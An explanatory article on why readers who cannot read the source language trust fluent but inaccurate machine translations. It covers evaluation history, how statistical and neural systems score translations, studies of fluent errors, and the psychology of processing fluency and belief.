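# Why readers trust fluent but inaccurate machine translations

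## What a reader can judge without knowing the source language

Google alone translates about a trillion words a month for more than a billion people, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). Many people use machine translation because they cannot read one of the two languages, so they cannot compare the translation with the original. They can usually tell whether it reads well, though, and researchers have been studying whether people take smooth wording as a sign that a translation is right, and how often this misleads them.

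A single line shows the difficulty. The film-maker David Hoffman once gave a talk about losing his film negatives in a fire. One of them survived because it was in another building, and he put it this way: "Sputnik" was downtown, the negative. It wasn't touched. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, took human translations of talks like this one into Arabic, Farsi and Korean and had neural translation systems turn them back into English. Four of the versions of Hoffman's line were these:

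| | Meaning mostly kept | Meaning mostly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to believe | "Sputnik" was in the city center, the negative. It was not affected. | "putnik" was an interactive film. |
| Harder to believe | sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched. | spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city, he didn't touch it. |

The rows reflect how likely raters thought it that each line matched its original, which is not quite the same as how smooth it is, though for these four the two nearly coincide. (The version at the top left is still a little odd. So is what Hoffman said.)

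Suppose a reader who knows only English sees one of these lines alone. The "putnik" line is an ordinary English sentence apart from a missing letter, so the reader would conclude that there was a film and that it was interactive. Nothing in the line hints that the original was about where something was, or that it escaped damage. The reader would probably accept the city-center line too, this time correctly. The "didn't look, never touched" line includes the name, the place and the fact that Sputnik was unharmed, but a reader might well dismiss all of this because the grammar is broken. The spaghetti line is a terrible translation, but it does little harm because hardly anyone would act on it.

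So this reader can tell the rows apart but not the columns.

### Fluency and adequacy

The field calls the two properties fluency and adequacy. Fluency is how natural and well formed a translation is in the target language, which is the reader's own. It is judged without the original text, or source. Adequacy, commonly called accuracy, is how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps.

The adequacy and fluency measures came from an effort by the US Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1990s to compare three translation systems it was funding. The systems worked on different principles and translated from different languages (French, Spanish and Japanese). The agency first tried panels of professional translators, who graded the output for errors of grammar, vocabulary and style. The translators were hard to recruit for a week or more at a time, had trouble agreeing, and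 needed an average of 26 minutes per passage. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) tested the two less demanding measures with nine judges who knew none of the source languages. Judging adequacy on a five-point scale took them 11 minutes per passage, and judging fluency took four.

Someone who doesn't know French can judge whether a translation from French is adequate by comparing it with a professional translation. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes a procedure in which the organisers divided a professional translation of each passage into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence. The judge looked for the information in each fragment anywhere in the machine translation and marked from 1 to 5 how much of it was there. The judge rated fluency without the professional translation, marking each sentence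 of the machine translation from 1 to 5 on whether it "reads like good English". The marks were then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the fragments or sentences in each passage.

The adequacy judges had no more access to the source than an ordinary user of a translation app. Without the professional translation, they could still have judged fluency but would have had to guess at adequacy.

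The early scores also suggest that machine output used to give readers plenty of reason to be careful. In January 1994 the French system scored 0.638 for adequacy and 0.524 for fluency, the Spanish one 0.377 and 0.176, and the Japanese one 0.147 and 0.114. The two scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but all three systems were worse at producing fluent English than at conveying the content.

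A translation is dangerous when it is fluent but inadequate. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) calls such translations misleading because they may lead a reader to a wrong conclusion. The term is more exact if it covers only errors the reader believes, since a fluent sentence can be too strange to fool anyone. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 fluent but inadequate segments among 43,911 that systems had submitted to a 2016 translation competition, just under 1 per cent. Such segments are rare, but a reader who doesn't know the source language may be unable to tell which they are.

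### The machines and their readers

The errors a machine translation system makes depend on how it works, and the technology has changed twice since the web made it popular. Google Translate launched in 2006 using statistical machine translation, which assembled sentences from phrase tables, lists of phrases and their likely equivalents learned from human translations. A separate language model, roughly a record of how often words and short phrases occur, helped it choose the most natural-sounding combination. In 2016, Google moved to neural machine translation, which uses a neural network trained on translated text. The network predicts each word from the source and the words it has already produced, so a sentence can stay well formed even when it no longer matches the source's meaning. Large language models, such as the Gemini models that Google now uses, have much broader training, and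 translation is only one of their many tasks.

For a long time, a professional usually corrected a machine translation before the public saw it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift to members of the public reading the raw output directly. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate that 99.97 per cent of users are not professional translators. People use machine translation at work as well as on holiday. The same paper cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in Britain, a third of whom had used it at work, most of them in health and social care. Few had any formal training in it.

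People use raw machine translation for roughly three purposes, and what they can check depends on the purpose. Someone reading a foreign news story for its gist knows the target language but not the source language, so they can judge the translation's fluency but have to guess at its adequacy. Most of the research is about this kind of reader. Someone passing information on, say by putting up a public notice in a language they don't speak, can't judge even the fluency of what they publish. In a conversation, each person alternates between these positions, because they can't read the translations of their own messages or the originals of the other person's.

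Carpuat and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots can translate as part of a larger task without the user noticing, which makes the translation's reliability even harder to assess. A person who asks a chatbot a question about a foreign-language document may never see anything labelled as a translation. Savoldi and colleagues add that language models tend to sound confident even when they are wrong.

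### Believing, trusting and relying

A monolingual reader can still form an opinion about a translation's accuracy. Martindale and colleagues call this believability, which is the reader's estimate, made without understanding the source, of how likely the translation is to match its meaning. They describe it as "predicted adequacy". Readers base it on fluency and on whether the content makes sense. The raters in their study found "we need a human body. we should eat it." fluent but did not believe it, and the translation was in fact inadequate. They believed "there was a fire on 9 days ago" despite its grammar, and it was adequate. Such cases show that believability and fluency are different concepts, although their scores were very close across the whole collection.

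Trust is broader than believability, which belongs to a particular translation. It is a reader's stated confidence in a translation or in the system that made it, and it can grow or fade over many encounters. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a translation, and over-reliance is acting on one that is wrong.

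Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Their examples are mostly of people who trust a machine but don't use it, because they are short of time or because switching it on is too much trouble. With translation, the reverse can easily happen, and people rely on a machine they don't trust. A parent who gets a school letter in a language they can't read may think very little of the translation app but follow its version anyway, because otherwise they won't know what the letter says.

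In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to choose between two pictures using English translations of Spanish messages. Visitors who were not bilingual often relied on wrong translations, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to having no way to check them and no alternative, rather than to high confidence. The task required everyone to pick a picture, so some reliance without trust was inevitable, but many real situations also force people to choose. People's reliance on a translation and their reported trust in it are therefore poor evidence of each other.

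Calibration is the match between how confident readers are and how often they are right. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what a system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Suppose a translation system gets nine sentences in ten right, and a reader is 90 per cent sure of every sentence. The reader is perfectly calibrated but can't tell from this which sentence is wrong. Clumsy wording sometimes reveals the error, but if the wrong sentence is as fluent as the other nine, the reader has only its content to go on.

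### Three claims in one

The usual summary of the research, that fluency drives trust in machine translation more than accuracy does, combines three claims. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

1. Readers who do not know the source language miss errors in fluent translations.
2. Clumsy wording costs a system more trust than wrong meaning does.
3. Polish itself raises belief, so that the same content gets more credit when it is better worded.

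Readers who don't know the source language can't compare a translation with the original, but they can still catch some fluent errors. Common sense is enough to catch some, as with the proposal to eat a human body, and a reader who knows the subject or has the surrounding text should catch more. Studies therefore need to measure how many errors readers miss, and whether the readers who miss them are sure of their judgment or guessing.

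The claim that clumsy wording reduces trust more than wrong meaning goes back to Martindale and Carpuat. In their pilot survey of 89 people in the United States, trust clearly dropped after a clumsy translation, but a fluent, wrong one had no significant effect. They suggest that either fluency matters more to readers or adequacy is harder for them to judge. They also note that in ordinary use, wrong meaning can only affect trust if the reader later finds out about it. If that fully explains the result, it shows only that readers missed the errors. To show that people mind bad wording more than bad information, researchers would have to reveal the error, make sure that readers understood it, and find that the clumsy wording still reduced trust more.

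The claim that polish makes readers trust a translation is the hardest to establish. A reader might accept "putnik" because it reads smoothly, or because they accept whatever the app gives them. Someone who believes every translation, even clumsy ones, will miss fluent errors for reasons unrelated to polish. Isolating the effect of polish requires keeping the meaning fixed and changing only the wording.

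Even then, trusting a fluent translation somewhat more can be reasonable, because fluent translations have tended to be more accurate. In earlier evaluations, fluency and adequacy scores rose and fell together so closely that the organisers of the main annual translation competition measured only adequacy in 2017. Readers make a mistake when they trust fluency more than its link to accuracy justifies, and that link weakens as systems come to write nearly everything fluently, including their mistranslations.

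## Why neural systems write well even when they translate badly

When a statistical system got the meaning of a sentence wrong, the wording was usually garbled too, which gave the reader some warning. Neural systems often give no such warning because they score possible translations differently.

### How a statistical system scored a translation

Call the source $x$ and a candidate translation $y$. The aim is to find the $y$ with the highest probability given the source, $p(y \mid x)$. Statistical systems split this probability up using Bayes' rule:

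$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

The source is the same for every candidate, so $p(x)$ makes no difference to which one wins. That leaves two factors. The phrase table supplied $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the source if $y$ were its translation, which stands for adequacy. The language model supplied $p(y)$, the probability of $y$ as a piece of text in the target language, which stands for fluency. Working systems took logarithms, added other components such as a model of word order, and gave each one a weight:

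$$\text{score}(y) = \lambda_1 \log p(x \mid y) + \lambda_2 \log p(y) + \dots$$

Engineers trained the components separately and then set the weights with a tuning algorithm, as Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) explain in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation*.

To translate a sentence, a phrase-based system cut it into short phrases, looked up equivalents for each, tried them in various combinations and orders, and kept the version with the best score. If the phrase table offered both "strong tea" and "powerful tea", the language model would give "strong tea" a higher score. But it could only choose among the phrases in the table, and it considered only a few words at a time. If the table had no entry for a word, the system usually copied the foreign word into the output. If the entries were poor, the phrases didn't fit together, and the language model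 couldn't write a new sentence to fix the problem. Gaps in the data that damaged the meaning therefore tended to damage the wording too.

### How a neural system scores one

A neural system uses one network for the whole job and writes the translation from left to right. The probability of the translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

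Here $y_t$ is the word in position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the words before it, and $T$ is the length of the translation. The formula has no separate term for adequacy.

Suppose the source gives the network almost no usable information, perhaps because its vocabulary hardly appeared in training. Then $x$ makes little difference to any of the factors:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \approx p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

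The product of these probabilities is roughly $p(y)$, the language model from the older formula without the adequacy factor. Each word still follows smoothly from the last, so the output is a likely sentence in the target language, but it may have nothing to do with the source.

For *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles trained neural and statistical systems to translate German into English, using a different kind of text for each pair of systems: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They tested every system on every kind of text. The neural and statistical systems did about equally well on the kind of text they were trained on, but the neural systems did worse on other kinds in almost every case. For instance, when trained on medical documents and tested on laws, the neural system scored 3.9 and the statistical one 10.2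 on BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

Both scores are dreadful, but the failures looked quite different. These are the systems' versions of a line from the subtitles, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"):

| Training text | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
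| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |
| Medical | Schaue by dich around. | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 |
| Software | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |

Three of the four bad statistical versions still contain German, which any reader would notice. The neural versions contain none and look like scraps of the training text: a line from a software manual, a piece of scripture, the misspelled title of a medicines agency document. There are exceptions, since the neural "Sughum gravecorn" would fool no one and the statistical error "And you see" is grammatical.

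Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) found the same pattern in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. On unfamiliar kinds of text, statistical output was mostly adequate but not fluent, while neural output was mostly fluent but not adequate.

Too little training data has a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on amounts of text ranging from 386 million words down to a 1,024th of that. With the smallest amount, the neural system turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish for "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With a 64th of the data, it produced Spanish for "Syrian strategy to counter the re-election of the Obama". This translation is much better but arguably more dangerous, since the reader's only clues to the error would be a stray article and the puzzling mention of Syria.

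A neural system can mistranslate a single word and still produce a fluent sentence. In one example, German police had surrounded a man ("einkesselte"), and the verb was missing from the training data of both the statistical and the neural system. The statistical system wrote "police einkesselte him". The neural system, which splits rare words into smaller pieces so that it can always attempt a translation, wrote "police stabbed him". Neural systems also left out more of the source text. Koehn and Knowles estimated that a neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 German words, against 2,274 for a statistical system with the same BLEU score. A monolingual reader has little chance of noticing an omission if the sentence still reads smoothly.

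Still, the neural systems translated 60 per cent of unseen words correctly, compared with 53 per cent for the statistical ones, and clearly outperformed them with the full English–Spanish data. They were also more fluent. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena compared the best neural and statistical entries for nine language directions in the 2016 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a language model, averaged about 10 per cent lower for the neural output. The one exception was translation into Finnish, where the statistical team had used a neural language model to choose among its system's candidate translations.

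### How much the source contributes

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the source's influence directly. They took the score that the network gave to its chosen word and traced it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step so that the total stayed the same. Every source word and every earlier target word ends up with a share of the prediction. For the word in position $t$, the shares add up to one:

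$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

The source's share of the influence on the first translated word is 1, because no translated words come before it. In an English–French system trained on a million sentence pairs, this share fell as the sentence went on. The fall isn't a fault in itself, because once most of a sentence is in place, there is less doubt about which part of the source comes next, and each new word has to fit the grammar of the words before it.

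More worryingly, when Voita and colleagues made the network continue an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even if the unrelated beginning was only one word long. This is probably because networks normally train by continuing correct translations, so they get no practice in recovering from a bad start. A training method that lets the network learn from its own attempts did raise the source's share.

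The unrelated beginnings were artificial. When the network continued its own translations, it used the source more than when it continued human ones, so in normal use it was far from ignoring the source. More training data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, also generally raised the source's share of influence. But these shares don't measure correctness, so a network could draw heavily on "einkesselte" and still write "stabbed".

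### How often it happened

Martindale and Carpuat's figure of just under 1 per cent for fluent but inadequate segments in WMT's 2016 competition comes from systems that research teams had built to translate news and that were tested on news. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) also looked at less favourable conditions. They built 36 systems, half neural and half statistical, to translate into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language and technology, they trained one system on general text, one on transcripts of TED talks, and one on both. All 36 then translated the same 1,982 segments from TED talks.

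The researchers had too much output to check by hand, so they wrote a program that flagged translations scoring above a fluency threshold and below an adequacy threshold.

- The fluency score depended on how predictable each word was from the four before it, allowing for how common the word is in general. The program averaged this over the middle half of the words, so that one odd name wouldn't sink a sentence. The researchers set the threshold so that 90 per cent of human translations would pass.
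- For adequacy, the program compared the translation with the original English, using BLEU and a second measure that gives credit for words with similar meanings. To find the thresholds, the researchers paired up unrelated sentences and chose cut-offs that would fail 99 per cent of the pairs. A translation had to fail on both measures.

The program flagged less than 2 per cent of each system's output, or fewer than 40 segments. Neural systems had higher rates than statistical ones, even when their BLEU scores were similar. The rates were highest for neural systems with scarce or mismatched training data, and further training on TED talks lowered them. The Chinese neural system with only general training had the highest rate. It translated a Chinese sentence meaning roughly "Crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills" as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".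 The statistical system with the same training data wrote "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which omits the crows but keeps the main meaning. The neural system trained only on TED talks also kept the main meaning, with "and the crow parents taught their kids like this".

The fluency score correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.36). Human judges agreed with 61 per cent of its "fluent" labels, but they had rated 57 per cent of all the sentences as fluent, so labelling every sentence fluent would have been almost as accurate. Martindale and colleagues expected the score to flag too many segments, which would make the true rates even lower. They argue that the comparison between systems still holds because errors on individual sentences partly cancel out over a whole test.

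The adequacy test has the opposite effect, because it was designed to catch translations about as far from the original as an unrelated sentence would be. The crow sentence is that far off, but "police stabbed him" might well not be, since most of it matches the original. The 2 per cent is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on complete nonsense in good English. It is little guide to how often a fluent sentence gets one important thing wrong. Finding out how many such errors readers believe would require experiments with people.

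### What current systems get wrong

Those systems are now outdated. Most entrants to the 2025 WMT competition used large language models, and the organisers had to look for harder texts to tell the systems apart. A language model still chooses each word based on the source and the words so far, but it uses the source far better than the older systems did. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that professional human translations ranked in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

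For most languages, bilingual annotators marked each error they found as minor or major. Across all the systems they checked, they found an average of 0.2 major errors per segment in translations from English into Japanese, 0.3 into Ukrainian, 0.6 into Italian, 1.7 into Icelandic and 2.0 into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Segments were roughly 100 words long, so the Japanese translations had about one major error every 500 words and the Icelandic ones had about one every 60. The comparison is approximate because different people marked each language, and the best systems presumably did better than the average. But even the top system for Maasai scored only 11.5 out of 100, while the top systems for the other languages scored between 82 and 95.

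Everyday text is easier to translate. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Cohere that, early in its training, could already translate more than 90 per cent of the training documents without major errors. The developers had to filter out the easy documents to find ones it could learn from.

Annotators for the 2026 competition also graded errors as minor or major. According to *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by one of the participating teams, they marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and classed 49.1 per cent as major. They didn't record what kind of error each one was. A major error could be a mistranslation that reads well or a sentence too garbled for anyone to trust, so the results can't show whether the remaining errors are mostly the fluent kind. The counts are also somewhat unreliable. In *Large Language Models for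 Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marking the same translations reached an overlap of at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they often disagreed about whether a small flaw in a nearly perfect translation was an error.

Scarce data is still a problem. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 language models by having them translate English into 29 other languages and back again. A panel of three language models then compared the results with the originals. Quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of a large collection of web pages, although newer models are narrowing the gap between languages. Most models also did little better than chance when judging the grammar of sentences that linguists had chosen to be difficult, and they tended to accept ungrammatical ones. In smaller languages,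 then, a model may fall short on both fluency and adequacy.

### Why the smoother version can be the less exact one

Better systems tend to be both more fluent and more accurate, but translators have long thought that one comes at the expense of the other. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* that both are true. Across a collection of translated passages, fluency and accuracy rise together, but among good translations of the same passage, the more fluent ones tend to be less accurate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole collection reverses inside the groups that make it up, here the different translations of each passage.

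Their example is "I issued you a refund of the book", with ratings out of 25 for three German versions:

| German version | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

"Gab" ("gave") is natural but less exact than "issued". "Stellte … aus" is exact, but it uses a past tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing.

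The explanation follows from Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

For a single passage, $p(x)$ is fixed. If the candidates are all good translations, $p(y \mid x)$ is about equally high for each, so the right-hand side is roughly constant. A gain in fluency on the left must then come with a loss in accuracy. The right-hand side changes from one passage to another, so fluency and accuracy can rise or fall together across passages.

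Lim and colleagues checked this against human ratings of translations from WMT. Accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39 over the whole collection, but the correlation was negative for most individual passages. The ratings support the trade-off better than the explanation for it. When they used a neural model's probabilities instead of ratings, Lim and colleagues again found a trade-off for most passages, but it was strong in different passages than in the ratings. The argument also assumes that all the candidates are good, so it applies to choices like "gab" but not to the crow sentence, which was fluent because it ignored the source altogether.

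Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for a similar tension in fiction. They analysed 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages, comparing published human translations with output from Google Translate and from a small version of TranslateGemma, Google's open translation model. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both fluency and faithfulness, so they controlled for length. The correlation between fluency and faithfulness was −0.083 overall, −0.078 for the human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma. Even the largest of these, the overall figure, corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the variation.

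Griebel and Underwood measured fluency and faithfulness with software, not reader ratings. For fluency, they reduced each paragraph to its sequence of parts of speech and had a program estimate how likely it was to come from a novel originally written in English. The English novels they used for comparison dated from 1800 to 1930, so a good translation could score lower for using modern English. For faithfulness, they used COMET-KIWI, a neural network that predicts translation quality from the source and the translation. They note that it may favour translations that closely follow the structure of the source, which are the least likely to read like original English. That bias alone could produce a small negative correlation between fluency and faithfulness. They also compared different paragraphs instead of rival versions of the same paragraph, and at that level Lim and colleagues had mostly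 found a positive correlation. The near-zero correlation for TranslateGemma is still suggestive, because it means that, by these measures, its more natural-sounding paragraphs were about as faithful as its awkward ones.

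## Why ease of reading is taken as a sign of accuracy

People who can't see the source tend to judge a translation's accuracy by its fluency, and there are three plausible explanations. Text that is easy to read may feel truer. Readers may have learned from years of bad machine translation that clumsy wording goes with wrong meaning. Or they may rely on fluency because they have little else to go by. All three could apply to the same reader, but they lead to different predictions about when fluency will affect belief.

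### Ease that feels like truth

Psychologists call the felt ease of processing information processing fluency. It differs from the fluency of a text, since a well-written paragraph about tax law can be hard going, but a clumsy sentence usually takes more effort than a smooth one with the same content. According to Schwarz (2023), people are more likely to accept a statement that is easy to process, and this can be true even when the ease has nothing to do with the content. One theory is that an easy statement feels familiar, so people wrongly attribute the ease to having heard it before and conclude that it is probably true.

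Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when its print is easier to read. They asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often than that, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

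The effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, give it as d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. This means that a random score from the easy condition would be higher than one from the hard condition about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Other experiments on print contrast have found values of d from 0.12 to 1.65. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but didn't believe them any more than low-contrast ones. After combining their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

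The effect of repetition is much better established. People tend to believe a statement more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect or illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in *The truth about the truth*. Ratings of the same statement rose by d = 0.39 between the first and second encounter, and repeated statements scored about 0.5 higher than new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and their estimate corrected for this was 0.37 on a nearly identical scale.

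But repetition is a poor proxy for fluency. Ye and colleagues describe another theory of the truth effect, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. Reading a fluent translation for the first time involves no such repetition. They also note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. That at least fits with the translation raters who didn't believe the fluent translation that proposed eating a human body.

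Foreign accents seem a closer comparison, because an accented speaker, like a clumsy translation, can make someone else's message harder to take in. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) had native and non-native English speakers record 45 trivia statements, such as that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel. To rule out prejudice about what foreigners know, they made sure listeners understood that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written. The 28 listeners included in the analysis marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but the gap between native and accented speakers is about 5 per cent of the line.

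Lev-Ari and Keysar then told another 27 listeners that the experiment was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less believable. These listeners rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones (7.52 and 7.47) but still rated heavily accented ones lower (6.9). Knowing about the bias seemed to help listeners correct for it only when the accent was mild.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, played similar statements to 65 students and found no difference in belief between native, Brazilian and Korean speakers (p = 0.83). Their statistics imply that accent explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between listeners. They hadn't checked whether these accents were hard to follow. Background noise did make the statements harder to understand,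 and it had no effect on belief either, though these groups had only 12 to 26 people each. In another experiment with 60 students, accented product reviews were clearly harder to understand but made no difference to what people thought the products should cost.

A later study, from 2021, reported that exposure to a foreign accent makes people trust its speakers more, but this finding has fared no better. Its entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, lists one attempt, by Barlow and colleagues in 2024, which failed. Accent didn't affect belief in that experiment, but it didn't affect comprehension either, so the result casts doubt on the accent effect without refuting the idea that difficulty reduces belief.

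Most of this evidence also concerns short statements, not translations. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, note that there is little research on visual ease and that most of it changes the colours of isolated statements or headlines. Participants judge whether a claim is true, whereas a reader of a translation has to judge whether it matches the source. Someone might be sure that Osorno is in Chile and still doubt that the original sentence was about Osorno.

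In the experiment closest to a test of wording, which Lev-Ari and Keysar cite, people judged "Woes unite foes" more accurate than "Woes unite enemies". The two sayings mean the same thing, so the rhyme probably made the difference. A mistranslated medicine label is very different from a rhyming proverb, though. Misattribution could well give polished translations a small advantage, but these experiments are weak evidence for a large one.

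### A cue that used to work

Readers might also trust fluent translations because doing so used to be sensible. Statistical systems made garbled mistakes, so people could learn to distrust clumsy text.

People can learn from feedback whether ease of reading is a sign of truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, had participants judge statements whose truth was obvious, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each answer whether they were right. The true statements were always in faint print and the false ones in clear print. When participants then judged statements whose truth they couldn't know, they believed the faint ones more. They also applied what they had learned to repetition, judging new statements to be truer than repeated ones.

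The habit may be harder to break when a lifetime of experience supports it. Silva and colleagues gave 45 students similar training and found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between clear print and truth. They had expected this, since people hear true things repeated more often than false ones. Unlike participants in this kind of training, users of a translation app seldom find out immediately whether they were right, so habits formed with older systems could easily outlast those systems.

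Learning may also explain the general feeling that things that are easy to understand are true, as Lev-Ari and Keysar think it does. The second explanation differs because it involves learning about machine translation in particular. If it is right, readers' trust in fluent translations should depend on the systems they are used to.

Whether the cue deserves any trust is a separate matter. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' theorem to argue that ease is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. The same theorem shows how much a reader can learn from the fluency of a translation:

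$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{accurate})\,P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{fluent})}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. An old system translates 100 sentences and gets 50 of them right. Of the accurate sentences, 60 per cent are fluent, compared with 10 per cent of the inaccurate ones. A new system gets 90 right, and 98 per cent of its accurate sentences and 90 per cent of its inaccurate ones are fluent. For the old system, the chance that a fluent sentence is accurate is

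$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 0.86$$

and for the new one it is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.9}{0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.882}{0.972} \approx 0.91$$

| Invented example, per 100 sentences | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fluent | 30 | 88 |
| Accurate but clumsy | 20 | 2 |
| Inaccurate but fluent | 5 | 9 |
| Inaccurate and clumsy | 45 | 1 |
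| Chance that any sentence is accurate | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a fluent sentence is accurate | 86% | 91% |
| Share of errors that are fluent | 10% | 90% |

With the old system, 50 per cent of all sentences are accurate, compared with 86 per cent of fluent ones. With the new system, the figures are 90 and 91 per cent, so fluency gives the reader almost no information about accuracy.

Suppose a reader accepts every fluent sentence and rejects every clumsy one. With the old system, the reader rejects 45 of the 50 errors, along with 20 good sentences. With the new system, the reader rejects only one of the 10 errors. The new system makes far fewer errors, but the reader accepts nine of them, up from five with the old system.

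A reader who believes a fluent sentence from the new system is right 91 per cent of the time, more often than before. Trust in fluent text can therefore be reasonable on average even as almost every error becomes invisible. How much this matters depends on what the text is for. Nine errors in 100 sentences may be fine for a restaurant review, but if errors fall independently, a 20-sentence letter in which every sentence is fluent has only about a 14 per cent chance of being entirely accurate.

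Distrusting clumsy sentences also becomes less useful with the new system. Only 31 per cent of the old system's clumsy sentences are accurate, compared with 64 per cent of the new system's, so a reader who rejects a clumsy sentence from the new system will usually reject an accurate translation.

Clumsy wording may still be a useful warning of errors in languages that current models translate badly. A reader who uses the same app for Japanese and Bhojpuri would need to trust fluency to a different degree in each language, and probably doesn't know how much to trust it in either.

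### Nothing else to go on

Perhaps readers consider fluency a poor guide to accuracy but use it because they have nothing better. Many visitors in the museum experiment had no strategy for checking a translation. Common sense is little help with an error such as a mistranslated appointment time, because the wrong time is usually as plausible as the right one.

If this is the whole explanation, polish should stop mattering once the reader has better evidence. Research on trivia statements partly supports this. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people's judgments depended on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Adding a picture that presumably made the statement easier to process, and gave no evidence about its truth, had no effect. But an earlier experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder found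 that repetition still raised belief when people also had advice about whether a statement was true, so better evidence doesn't always cancel the effect of ease.

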